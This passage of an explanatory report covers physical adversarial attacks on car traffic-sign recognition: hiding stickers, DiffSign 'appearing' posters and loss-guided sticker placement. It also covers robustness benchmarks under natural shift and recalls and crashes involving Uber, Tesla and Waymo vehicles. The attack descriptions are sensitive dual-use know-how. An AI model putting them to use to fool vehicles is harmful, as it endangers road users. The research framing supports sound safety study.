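The study tested four popular cars, and its claim to cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is overstated. It reached that figure by adding up the sales of all five brands on the list, although it tested only four, and by assuming that one model represents everything a brand sells.

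Wang and colleagues didn't try to make a stop sign read as a speed limit. They left such attacks for later work, partly because the outcome would depend on whether a car lets a new reading replace an old one. Two of their cars don't recognise stop signs, and C1 doesn't recognise speed limits. The study therefore can't show whether cars on sale are prone to the error that made the original stickers famous.

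### What a car's memory does to an attack

To explain why so many attacks failed, the team tested how the cars store signs. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. The team calls this kind of memory spatial memorization.

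Simple arithmetic shows how much this memory hurts hiding attacks and helps appearing attacks. Suppose a car gets 20 separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and suppose the outcomes are independent, like coin tosses. An attack that has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time will hide it all 20 times with probability $0.9^{20}$, which is about 12%. Now suppose a poster has only a 10% chance each time of passing for a real sign. The probability that it never does is also $0.9^{20}$, so the car stores a false sign about 88% of the time. In general, if an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $m$ chances,

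$$\Pr(\text{sign stays hidden})=p^{m},\qquad \Pr(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-p)^{m}$$

Wang and colleagues use a model in which $m$ is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, divided by the distance it travels in the time it needs to store one. A faster car therefore has a smaller $m$. Three of the cars could store a sign in one second. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car has one chance per second to store the sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding it each time, the attack would succeed on about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. If the model is right, the rooftop speed limit made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary road.

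The team also used the model to rescore the older attacks on academic detectors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of storage times. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames between 0 and 30 metres. But it worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would have many chances to store the sign, so the estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach was 6.6%. The hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues fell from 87.1% to 45.1% when rescored. Their appearing attack, which had scored lower than the hiding attack when the team counted frames, scored 87.6%.

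Real camera frames are not independent, however. If a detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. This correlation moves the estimates closer to the single-frame figures. In the extreme case where all 20 chances have the same outcome, the 90% attack hides the sign 90% of the time, the 10% poster works 10% of the time and memory makes no difference. The chances in the rooftop tests may have been strongly correlated. If they were independent, some attacks should have worked on one drive and failed on the next, but each of the 30 combinations gave the same result all three times.

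Wang and colleagues suggest that memory might be one major reason for the low success rate. As evidence, they tried the three hiding attacks on six academic detectors that the attacks hadn't been computed for. The model gave an average success rate of 12.6%, which is much closer to the 6.67% on real cars than the frame-by-frame average of 39.1% is.

The test results don't fit this explanation very well. C1 resisted all six attacks even though it had no memory for signs. If memory were the main protection, it should have been the easiest to fool. C2 was the only car that any attack fooled, and it remembered signs for at least a minute. Memory can't help a car that never detects the sign, which seems to be what happened with C2. Something else must have protected C1. The attack patterns probably didn't transfer to its network.

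This comparison can't show that memory is unimportant, because it includes only two cars that read stop signs. C1 and C2 presumably differ in many other ways, and memory may have protected C2 from some of the four attacks that failed on it. The team guesses that C2 may be weak because its manufacturer tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or because its network is older than the academic ones. Maps probably don't explain the failed attacks, because no map would include a sign that researchers had just put up on a roof.

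### Making signs appear

If the memory model is even roughly right, an attacker would do better to fake a sign than to hide one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two commercial cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two of them had also worked on the rooftop study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

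DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, a program that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. It adjusts the noise and the model's other inputs until the detector YOLO v5 reports a traffic sign in the picture. A second network checks that the picture still matches a description such as a ghost painted on a board, which keeps out telltale features like the word "STOP". The result looks more like street art than like the noisy patterns of earlier attacks. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

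The team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres across and drove the cars past them ten times in each arrangement, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure it had cleared any stored sign, so a single success couldn't count several times. One car displayed a nonexistent 5 km/h speed limit, and the other a nonexistent "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97%.

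This contrasts sharply with the 6.67% for hiding attacks, in the direction the memory model predicts. But memory is probably not the whole reason, because the DiffSign posters also transferred unusually well in individual frames, and a poster that works in most frames doesn't need much help from a car's memory. In a digital test on eight academic detectors, the posters produced a false stop sign in 82.7% of cases on average. The older appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues averaged 17.0%, with 98.6% on the detector it was computed for and much less on the rest.

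Other researchers try to make alterations harder for people to notice. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confine the pattern to the rim of the sign and leave the numbers and symbols in the middle unchanged. They report success rates of up to 90%, but they attack classifiers, so the objections that Lu and colleagues raised against the original stickers in 2017 also apply to this result.

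Ma and colleagues tested how a vehicle would respond only in a driving simulator. The simulated vehicle stopped for their false stop sign in all ten trials and never stopped for the older attacks, apparently because its detector picked up the new poster from much farther away. The two real cars showed their false signs on a dashboard or central screen, but neither was tested with a false stop sign, and the researchers didn't measure whether the cars braked.

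## How much does recognition suffer when nobody is attacking?

A few stickers in random places do little harm to the sign classifiers that researchers have tested. Errors become common when something covers more than about half of the sign or the one detail that distinguishes it from similar signs, or when the training data didn't include the sign's design. Most of these tests use images already cropped to the sign, so they don't measure how well networks find signs in a larger scene.

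### Stickers that nobody computed

The 2017 experiment did not compare computed stickers with arbitrary ones. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) came close to doing so in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*. They trained 11 classifiers on the German benchmark, then pasted pictures of ordinary stickers onto its photographs, matching each photograph's brightness, contrast and blur. Accuracy did not drop significantly when they put up to five stickers in random places, covering up to 20% of the sign.

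They then used a program to choose the positions. It tried each sticker in 100 random positions, kept the combination that raised the network's loss the most, and repeated the process for the next sticker. Two or three ordinary-looking stickers placed this way could bring accuracy on the "children crossing" sign close to zero. The 30 km/h sign was the easiest to disrupt, because only the 3 distinguishes it from the 20 and 80 signs. The stop sign was the hardest, because its word stretches across the whole face and no other sign in the German set has eight sides.

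For a field test, the team put stickers on real signs and filmed them with a phone on the dashboard while driving towards them from 50 metres. They also recreated the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues for comparison. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the video frames.

| Sign | Unaltered | Eykholt and colleagues' attack, rebuilt | Ordinary stickers in chosen places |
|---|---|---|---|
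| 30 km/h | 97.85 | 29.22 | 0.71 |
| Yield | 100 | 67.12 | 2.59 |
| Stop | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No entry | 99.64 | 71.95 | 5.15 |
| Children crossing | 100 | 1.13 | 0.7 |

In the stop sign row, the newer networks classified the sign correctly in every frame, whereas Eykholt and colleagues' German network had read a stickered stop sign as Speed Limit 80 in 12 of 15 photographs. This doesn't clearly refute the famous result, because Bayzidi and colleagues rebuilt the attack and tried it on only two hand-picked networks for this sign. Still, the newer networks use images of 299 by 299 pixels instead of 32 by 32, and the original attack may have succeeded partly because its target networks received so little detail. Bayzidi and colleagues suspect that the rebuilt attack worked on other signs mainly by covering important details, and that the computed texture added little.

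The result for random stickers is an average, while the result for chosen places is close to a worst case. But each chosen place was one of 100 random ones, so vandals will occasionally put a sticker in a bad place by accident. With enough stickered speed limit signs in a country, a few will have the 3 covered. The random test also used only digital overlays, and the team didn't try materials such as fluorescent stickers, which might look very different to a camera.

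It is hard to tell how many signs carry such damage. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) uses 970 pairs of inspection photographs from National Highways, which runs England's main roads. Only 20 show a vandalised sign face, while 184 show one that is loose or has come off. Vandalism is the rarest kind of damage in the collection, though roughly four in ten of the signs are damaged, so it can't be a typical sample of the road network. Old stickers may be more common in Germany. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which describes a set of computer-generated sign images, reports that worn stickers are common in the real images. If German training photographs already contain stickers, a few more are hardly a shift, which may help explain why random stickers had so little effect.

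### Branches, snow and foreign signs

Recognition suffers more when more of the sign is covered. For *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025), Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues had volunteers photograph signs in city streets, some in full view and some partly hidden by branches, billboards and other objects. A recent YOLO model trained only on fully visible signs recognised 95% of visible signs but 64% of partly hidden ones. It did worst when more than 50 to 60% of the sign was hidden, though a person might also fail to recognise some of those signs.

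Two other networks got 56.25% and 52.08% of the hidden signs right. Those percentages match 27 and 25 correct answers out of 48, so the test set may have been very small. With 48 photographs, the standard error would be about seven percentage points. The study gives no comparable score on visible signs for these two networks, so the loss from hiding the sign is unknown.

Once the training set included real photographs of hidden signs, the best network reached 99% accuracy. Networks trained instead on clean photographs with squares and stripes pasted on scored between 55% and 82% on real hidden signs. Artificial coverings worked better in *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning*, where they raised one network's accuracy on German speed limit signs by 17% when 61 to 70% of the sign was covered.

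Much of the testing for bad weather uses simulation, which lets researchers compare the same scene with and without snow. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, added rain, snow, haze, blur and the effects of a dirty lens to road video. On *CURE-TSR* (2017), an earlier dataset of signs under similar controlled conditions, recognition suffered severely for every method tested, and blur, bad exposure and video compression errors were among the most damaging conditions. Simulated snow usually falls between the camera and the sign, but real snow can also stick to the sign and cover the digits. In that case, the results for stickers and branches may be a better guide.

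A change of country can reduce recognition more than bad weather does, at least for a network trained on only one country's signs. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, generated images of 24 kinds of sign in three versions, with the current Austrian pictograms, a proposed new Austrian set and the German ones. The three versions of each image were identical except for the pictogram, and even had the same rain pattern. A network trained on the German pictograms labelled 98.9% of German test images correctly, but only 82.0% of current Austrian ones and 77.4% of the proposed ones. By comparison, accuracy fell by about five percentage points from the lightest to the heaviest level of pixelation when networks were trained and tested at the same level.

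A few signs caused most of the loss. The network trained on German signs recognised the current Austrian "truck trailer" sign only 1.13% of the time, often classifying it as "truck". That sign alone accounts for about 4 of the 17 points lost. Maletzky and colleagues expect a driver who knows only Austrian signs to understand a German one immediately. They also note that carmakers usually train on signs from many countries, so a real system should do better than their networks.

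A much larger benchmark suggests that it would. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged public collections from around the world into TS-1M, a dataset with 454 kinds of sign, and tested 19 models. To imitate a move to a new country, they left out each of ten existing datasets in turn and retrained every model without it. For the nine datasets that come from a single region, they also left out every other image from that region. ResNet-50 is a standard image network. CLIP was first trained to match images with captions and then, like the other models, trained on the signs.

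| Test images in TS-1M | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Ten held-out datasets, average | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Poland, held out | 84.6% | 97.2% |
| Germany, held out | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Kinds of sign with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |

ResNet-50's average on unfamiliar datasets is 3.6 points below its score on the whole test set, far less than the loss between Germany and Austria. The two rows use different images, so 3.6 points isn't an exact measure of the loss from crossing a border. But training data with signs from dozens of places probably already includes something close to the new design. *TSCLIP* (2024) compares signs from ten regions and shows that even basic signs vary in design, including Stop, No Parking and No Overtaking.

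### Photographs of everyday things

Road signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to read. Researchers have studied natural shift more widely on photographs of ordinary objects, and each benchmark covers a different kind of change.

ImageNet-C is the set of digitally corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich built. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a network's errors on each corruption $c$ by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network, summing over the five levels of severity $s$:

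$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored about 77. Nearly all of that improvement came from better accuracy on clean photographs, and the number of extra errors caused by corruption hardly changed. In 2025, Meta reported a score just under 20 for its image network DINOv3. That is real progress, but what kind is less clear, because networks now learn from enormous collections of web images. These surely include plenty of blurred and badly compressed ones, so the corruptions in the test may no longer be a shift for such networks. According to *LAION-C* (2025), how far these models generalise is still underexplored.

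ImageNetV2, the second test set, contains no corrupted images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original process for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best models on the old set were generally still the best on the new one, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. The team concluded that the new images were in some way slightly harder for networks. DINOv3 gets about 88% on the original test set and 81% on the new one, a smaller gap of about 7 points.

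Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet by asking people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions about how to turn each object, where to put it and where to stand. A chair might lie on its side on a bed. Networks that did well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on these photos. DINOv3 now scores about 79% on ObjectNet, where the leading networks of 2019 misclassified most images.

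*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested more unusual poses by rendering 3D models of objects, many of them vehicles, at random angles and positions. Inception v3 recognised the objects in their usual poses but was wrong on 97% of the random ones. It could label a school bus on its side as a snowplough. Most of these poses will never occur on a road, so the 97% isn't an estimate of how often a self-driving car would err. But lorries do overturn, and misreading one would be dangerous. About three quarters of the misleading poses also fooled a YOLO detector trained on different photographs.

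*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) kept an object's appearance the same and changed its surroundings. The researchers cut an object, such as an elephant, out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in another, such as a photograph of a living room. Detectors found it in some positions, missed it in others and sometimes gave it a different label. The pasted object could even make detectors miss or relabel objects it didn't touch. Pasting leaves artificial edges, so the demonstration shows that detectors depend on the rest of the scene but doesn't show how often this matters in real photographs.

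### Effective robustness

A model can do better under distribution shift simply because it is more accurate in general. To separate this effect from robustness itself, Taori and colleagues compare each model's accuracy under shift with what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

Take three invented standard models. Their accuracies on an ordinary test set are 60%, 70% and 80%, and on a shifted one 40%, 52% and 64%. Plotted with ordinary accuracy along the bottom and shifted accuracy up the side, the three points lie on a straight line:

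$$\text{shifted}=1.2\times\text{ordinary}-32$$

Now two new models arrive. The first scores 85% and 70%, the best result so far on the shifted set. But the line predicts 70% for a model with its ordinary accuracy, so its effective robustness is zero. The second scores 75% and 66%. The line predicts 58%, so it has an effective robustness of 8 points, even though it makes more mistakes than the first model on both sets. In general, if $\beta$ is the fitted prediction,

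$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

where $P$ is the ordinary distribution and $Q$ the shifted one. Taori and colleagues stretch both axes near 0% and 100% before fitting, because accuracy can't go past either end. A buyer should care about shifted accuracy itself. Effective robustness is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a new training method did anything special.

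Taori and colleagues found that most models' accuracy on naturally shifted images was close to what their ImageNet accuracy predicted. The main exceptions had trained on much larger and more varied collections of images. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP did far better than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. OpenAI compared a version of CLIP that had never trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs with ResNet-101, a network with the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.2%). On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNetV2, where CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 scored 64.3%.

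Whether that counts as robustness depends on which images are ordinary for a model trained on a large part of the web, since its training data may already include unusual photographs of chairs. When Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured ordinary accuracy on several test sets chosen to reflect the different training collections, instead of on ImageNet alone, most of the advantage of models like CLIP disappeared.

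The road sign results of Zhao, Qi and colleagues allow a rough, more recent check of how well ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. When each model's average accuracy on the ten held-out datasets is plotted against its accuracy on the whole TS-1M test set, a straight line passes within 0.4 points of all 15 image-only networks. Each extra point of ordinary accuracy goes with about 1.3 extra points on unfamiliar datasets. CLIP is about 0.9 points above the line, and the other three vision-language models, which also combine images with text, are 0.5 to 1.5 points below it. CLIP's ordinary accuracy would therefore predict about 3.6 points of its 4.5-point lead over ResNet-50 on unfamiliar datasets. The check is rough because every held-out score comes from a separately trained copy of the model, and because CLIP's ordinary accuracy lies beyond the range of the 15 networks.

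### What an average conceals

CLIP's 4.5-point lead is an average that combines a lead of more than 12 points on Polish signs with a small deficit on German ones. Averages over images also give common signs more weight. On the smallest crops, ResNet-50 labels 87.7% of images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 77.7% if every kind of sign counts equally. CLIP's accuracy falls from 93.1% to 85.8% under the same weighting.

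Some benchmarks deliberately collect images that models get wrong. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-A as a set of unmodified real photographs that are difficult for standard ImageNet models. In OpenAI's comparison, the same trained ResNet-101 classified 76.2% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 2.7% of those in ImageNet-A. CLIP classified 77.1% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, but they were chosen because they were hard for an older kind of network, and other images will be hard for CLIP.

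Real-world shifts also occur in combination. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that large pre-trained models do well on datasets built to contain a known shift but are often less effective on real-world datasets, which may combine several unnoticed shifts. One training method designed for unfamiliar data averaged 80.8% on the controlled datasets and 65.9% on the real-world ones. The two groups of datasets also involve different tasks, so the shifts may not explain the whole gap.

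A test set can easily miss such combinations. Suppose that snow partly covers 2% of the signs a car passes, 3% are badly faded and 1% are of a rare kind. If these are independent, all three apply to six signs in a million. The TS-1M test set has 233,611 images, so it would contain one or two such signs, and a network that got them all wrong would lose less than a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. A fleet of cars passing ten million signs a day would encounter about 60 of them daily, and probably more, because old signs and snow tend to occur on the same mountain roads.

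## What has gone wrong on real roads, and what catches the errors?

The best-documented failures of automated vehicles on public roads involve a pedestrian, glare, gates, school buses, floodwater and construction zones. None of the investigations and recalls discussed here began with a sign altered to deceive a car. In several cases the sensors detected the hazard early enough, but the software then wrongly predicted what would happen next or made the wrong decision about what to do.

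### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software labelled her.

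| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
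| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The car had radar, 11 cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the perception system failed to classify her correctly. It kept changing her label and never labeled her a pedestrian.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was moving steadily across the road. Instead, it relied on preset assumptions for each label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It had no preset goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could have predicted her path from her movement if it had kept the label "pedestrian".

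Planning failed as well. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

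A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking when the label first changed to "bicycle", about 50 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could build up to that only gradually, so a car at 44.6 mph would need about 42 metres to stop. By the time the software predicted a collision, about 22 metres remained.

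Two other safeguards were missing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and the operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

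Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when a crash is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is plausible, since radar had detected her before then. But the engineers already knew this case when they revised the software, so the claim is weak evidence of how it would handle other unusual pedestrians.

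### Cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must stay attentive. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into crashes involving FSD in poor visibility.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes of this kind. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

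Perception failed in two ways here. The cameras and networks missed a vehicle, and a separate program that should recognise when the cameras can't see well enough didn't do so in time. The second failure matters because the design depends on handing control to a person. Tesla started work on an update to that program in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

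NHTSA hasn't established a crash rate or a defect. It suspects that crashes went unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data, and nine crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how many miles FSD drove in similar conditions. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering 3,203,754 vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA links that document to the limits of relying on vision alone, but the letter isn't evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes.

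In October 2026 a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends cautions that investigators had not confirmed his account, so the crash can't yet be counted as a failure of perception or any other part of the software.

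### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns the cars, so a recall normally means updating their software or limiting where they drive.

At least two of Waymo's recalls involve perception. In one, cars running software from before November 2024 hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which gives Waymo's account, attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without separating the two. NHTSA had cited seven collisions and Waymo reported nine more, none of which injured anyone.

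The other recall concerns signs. On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning failure and the second a perception failure. The Phoenix events resemble a successful hiding attack in their effect, although the filing mentions no tampering with the signs.

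In other recalls, the cars detected what mattered but still did the wrong thing. An American school bus has a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on and off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses, or began to, and then drove on while the arm was still out or the red lights were flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an update had changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. The predictions were sometimes wrong, so the software treated the car as being in the bus's way, and a planning rule against blocking buses made the car drive on illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

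The flood recall is a clearer planning failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove into it at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that was meant to keep the cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely, but did not change how they assess water. Waymo did this by narrowing the operational design domain, the stated roads, weather and other conditions in which the cars are meant to work.

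By November 2026 two of the earlier fixes were in doubt. NHTSA began examining the school bus remedy because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The construction zone problem had also returned in a similar form. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's account of the new filings, counts 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events and described them as "unusual circumstances", which does not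 identify the stage that failed.

A second recall that month concerned officers directing traffic by hand. In May an officer had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. According to AutoSpies, the way ahead seemed clear, so the car set off again and hit a vehicle hidden behind a large obstruction. The car had read the signal correctly but did not retain it. Many commercial sign recognition systems retain a sign after it goes out of view, but an officer's signal has no fixed place on the road and can change at any moment.

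### How often the cars crash

A list of failures doesn't show how often they happen. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* repeats Waymo's claim that its cars do better than comparable human drivers and greatly reduce injury crashes. The published figures behind such claims come largely from the company. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

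A driver who constantly made gross errors wouldn't achieve differences this large. But the data cover driving on ordinary streets up to January 2025, so they don't apply to the freeway trips that led to the 2026 recalls. Serious crashes are also rare, so the 85% depends on a small number of events.

An injury rate also leaves out most of what the recalls describe. The 16 collisions with gates and chains injured nobody, and the school bus offences caused no collisions, though passing a stopped school bus could kill a child even after many harmless passes. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still make mistakes that few human drivers would, as when seven cars drove into closed lanes on the same day.

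### Why not just knock the sign over?

The McAfee tape and the rooftop posters were experiments, and the records discussed here include no malicious sign attack on a vehicle in traffic. Their absence is weak evidence that nobody has tried. If stickers made a car miss a stop sign and no other traffic was coming, nobody would have a reason to file a report. After a crash, investigators would have to think to photograph the sign and run the picture through the car's own network.

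A simpler reason for the absence may be that attackers have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues asked in 2018 what someone who wanted self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction would do. Computing a sticker pattern takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the car's network. Knocking the sign over takes little effort and no expertise, and it works regardless of distance, angle, lighting or the model the car uses. Covering the sign with a bag or a picture of a different sign would also work.

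They were partly arguing about where research effort should go. Cars have to cope with fallen and missing signs anyway, and with pedestrians whose T-shirts have road signs printed on them. If engineers make a classifier resist tiny changes but it then misreads more ordinary signs, they may have made the car less safe. Real saboteurs have so far behaved much as one would expect from the objection. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

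One reply is that a computed pattern could cause harm for longer than a missing sign. A missing stop sign endangers every driver, so somebody will soon report it, whereas people can still read a sign with a few stickers, and the road authority may leave it up for months. Gilmer and colleagues partly grant this, saying that subtler attacks can be easier to deny and can take longer to detect. But the 2017 stickers were far from subtle, and nobody has shown how long an altered sign would stay up on a real street.

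Another reply is that removing a sign only takes an instruction away, whereas an altered sign or poster can add a false one, such as a speed limit of 85 or a stop in the middle of a fast road. Even a car that copes perfectly with missing signs has no defence against false instructions. An attacker could put up a counterfeit sign instead, but human drivers would see it too, and some would report it. The DiffSign posters avoid this problem because most people don't take them for signs. The objection is therefore much weaker against appearing attacks than against hiding attacks.

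Human drivers make their mistakes separately, whereas cars with the same software can all make the same one. In its construction zone recall filing, Waymo reported the defect in all 3,871 recalled vehicles. A pattern that fooled one car would probably fool others running the same software, so a single poster on a busy road could affect hundreds of cars a day. But the pattern would have to suit that particular network, and in the rooftop tests most patterns failed on most cars. Shared software also makes it easier to fix the whole fleet. Waymo updated every affected driverless car within two weeks, and no road authority could correct a mistake in every human driver that quickly.

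Together, the replies justify research on false signs and on attacks that transfer between models. But they do little to defend the scenario that made the stickers famous, in which someone works hard to hide a stop sign they could simply remove.

### From a misread sign to a crash

Even if a car misreads a stop sign, several things can still prevent a crash. The protection each one gives depends on what the others have already missed.

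A map made in advance can catch some errors in reading signs. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on routes that the company had mapped in detail, including the signs and traffic signals. A car with such a map can stop at a junction even if its network reads the stop sign as a speed limit. But a map shows only what was there when it was made, so it helps least with temporary signs. The Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs for construction that was planned in advance, and part of the remedy was to identify planned closures before a car arrived. Cars must still sometimes obey signs that aren't on their maps, and an attacker can exploit this by faking a temporary sign.

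Extra cameras protect against a dirty lens or a broken camera, but they help less against altered signs. A printed pattern looks much the same to every camera that faces it, and attackers already design patterns to work from many angles. If the same network processes all the pictures, it may make the same mistake on each of them.

Lidar and radar work differently from a camera, so they complement it better. They can detect a board on a post but generally can't read it, so they do little to correct a sign the software has mislabeled. They are more useful later, when the car has entered the junction by mistake and has to avoid whatever is there. The Tempe crash shows the limit of this protection. Uber's car had all three kinds of sensor and none of them broke down, but the software combined their output into one label at a time, and every later step depended on that label.

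A car that runs a stop sign hits something only if something is crossing. At an open junction, a roof lidar with a range of 100 metres, roughly the same as the Uber car's, could detect a vehicle approaching from the side at 45 mph about five seconds before it arrived. In a city, buildings and parked lorries can reduce that warning time to almost nothing. The Waymo car that lost sight of the officer hit a vehicle that had been behind an obstruction. Stop signs matter most at junctions where the view is blocked in this way.

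Human supervision is the last safeguard, and it tends to get worse as the automation improves. People stop paying attention when they rarely have to intervene, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Less than five months before the Tempe crash, Uber had cut its crew from two people to one. NBC News later found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Even an alert driver needs to know that something is wrong. In its July letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine poor-visibility crashes may not have realised that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they had to intervene.

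### When safeguards fail together

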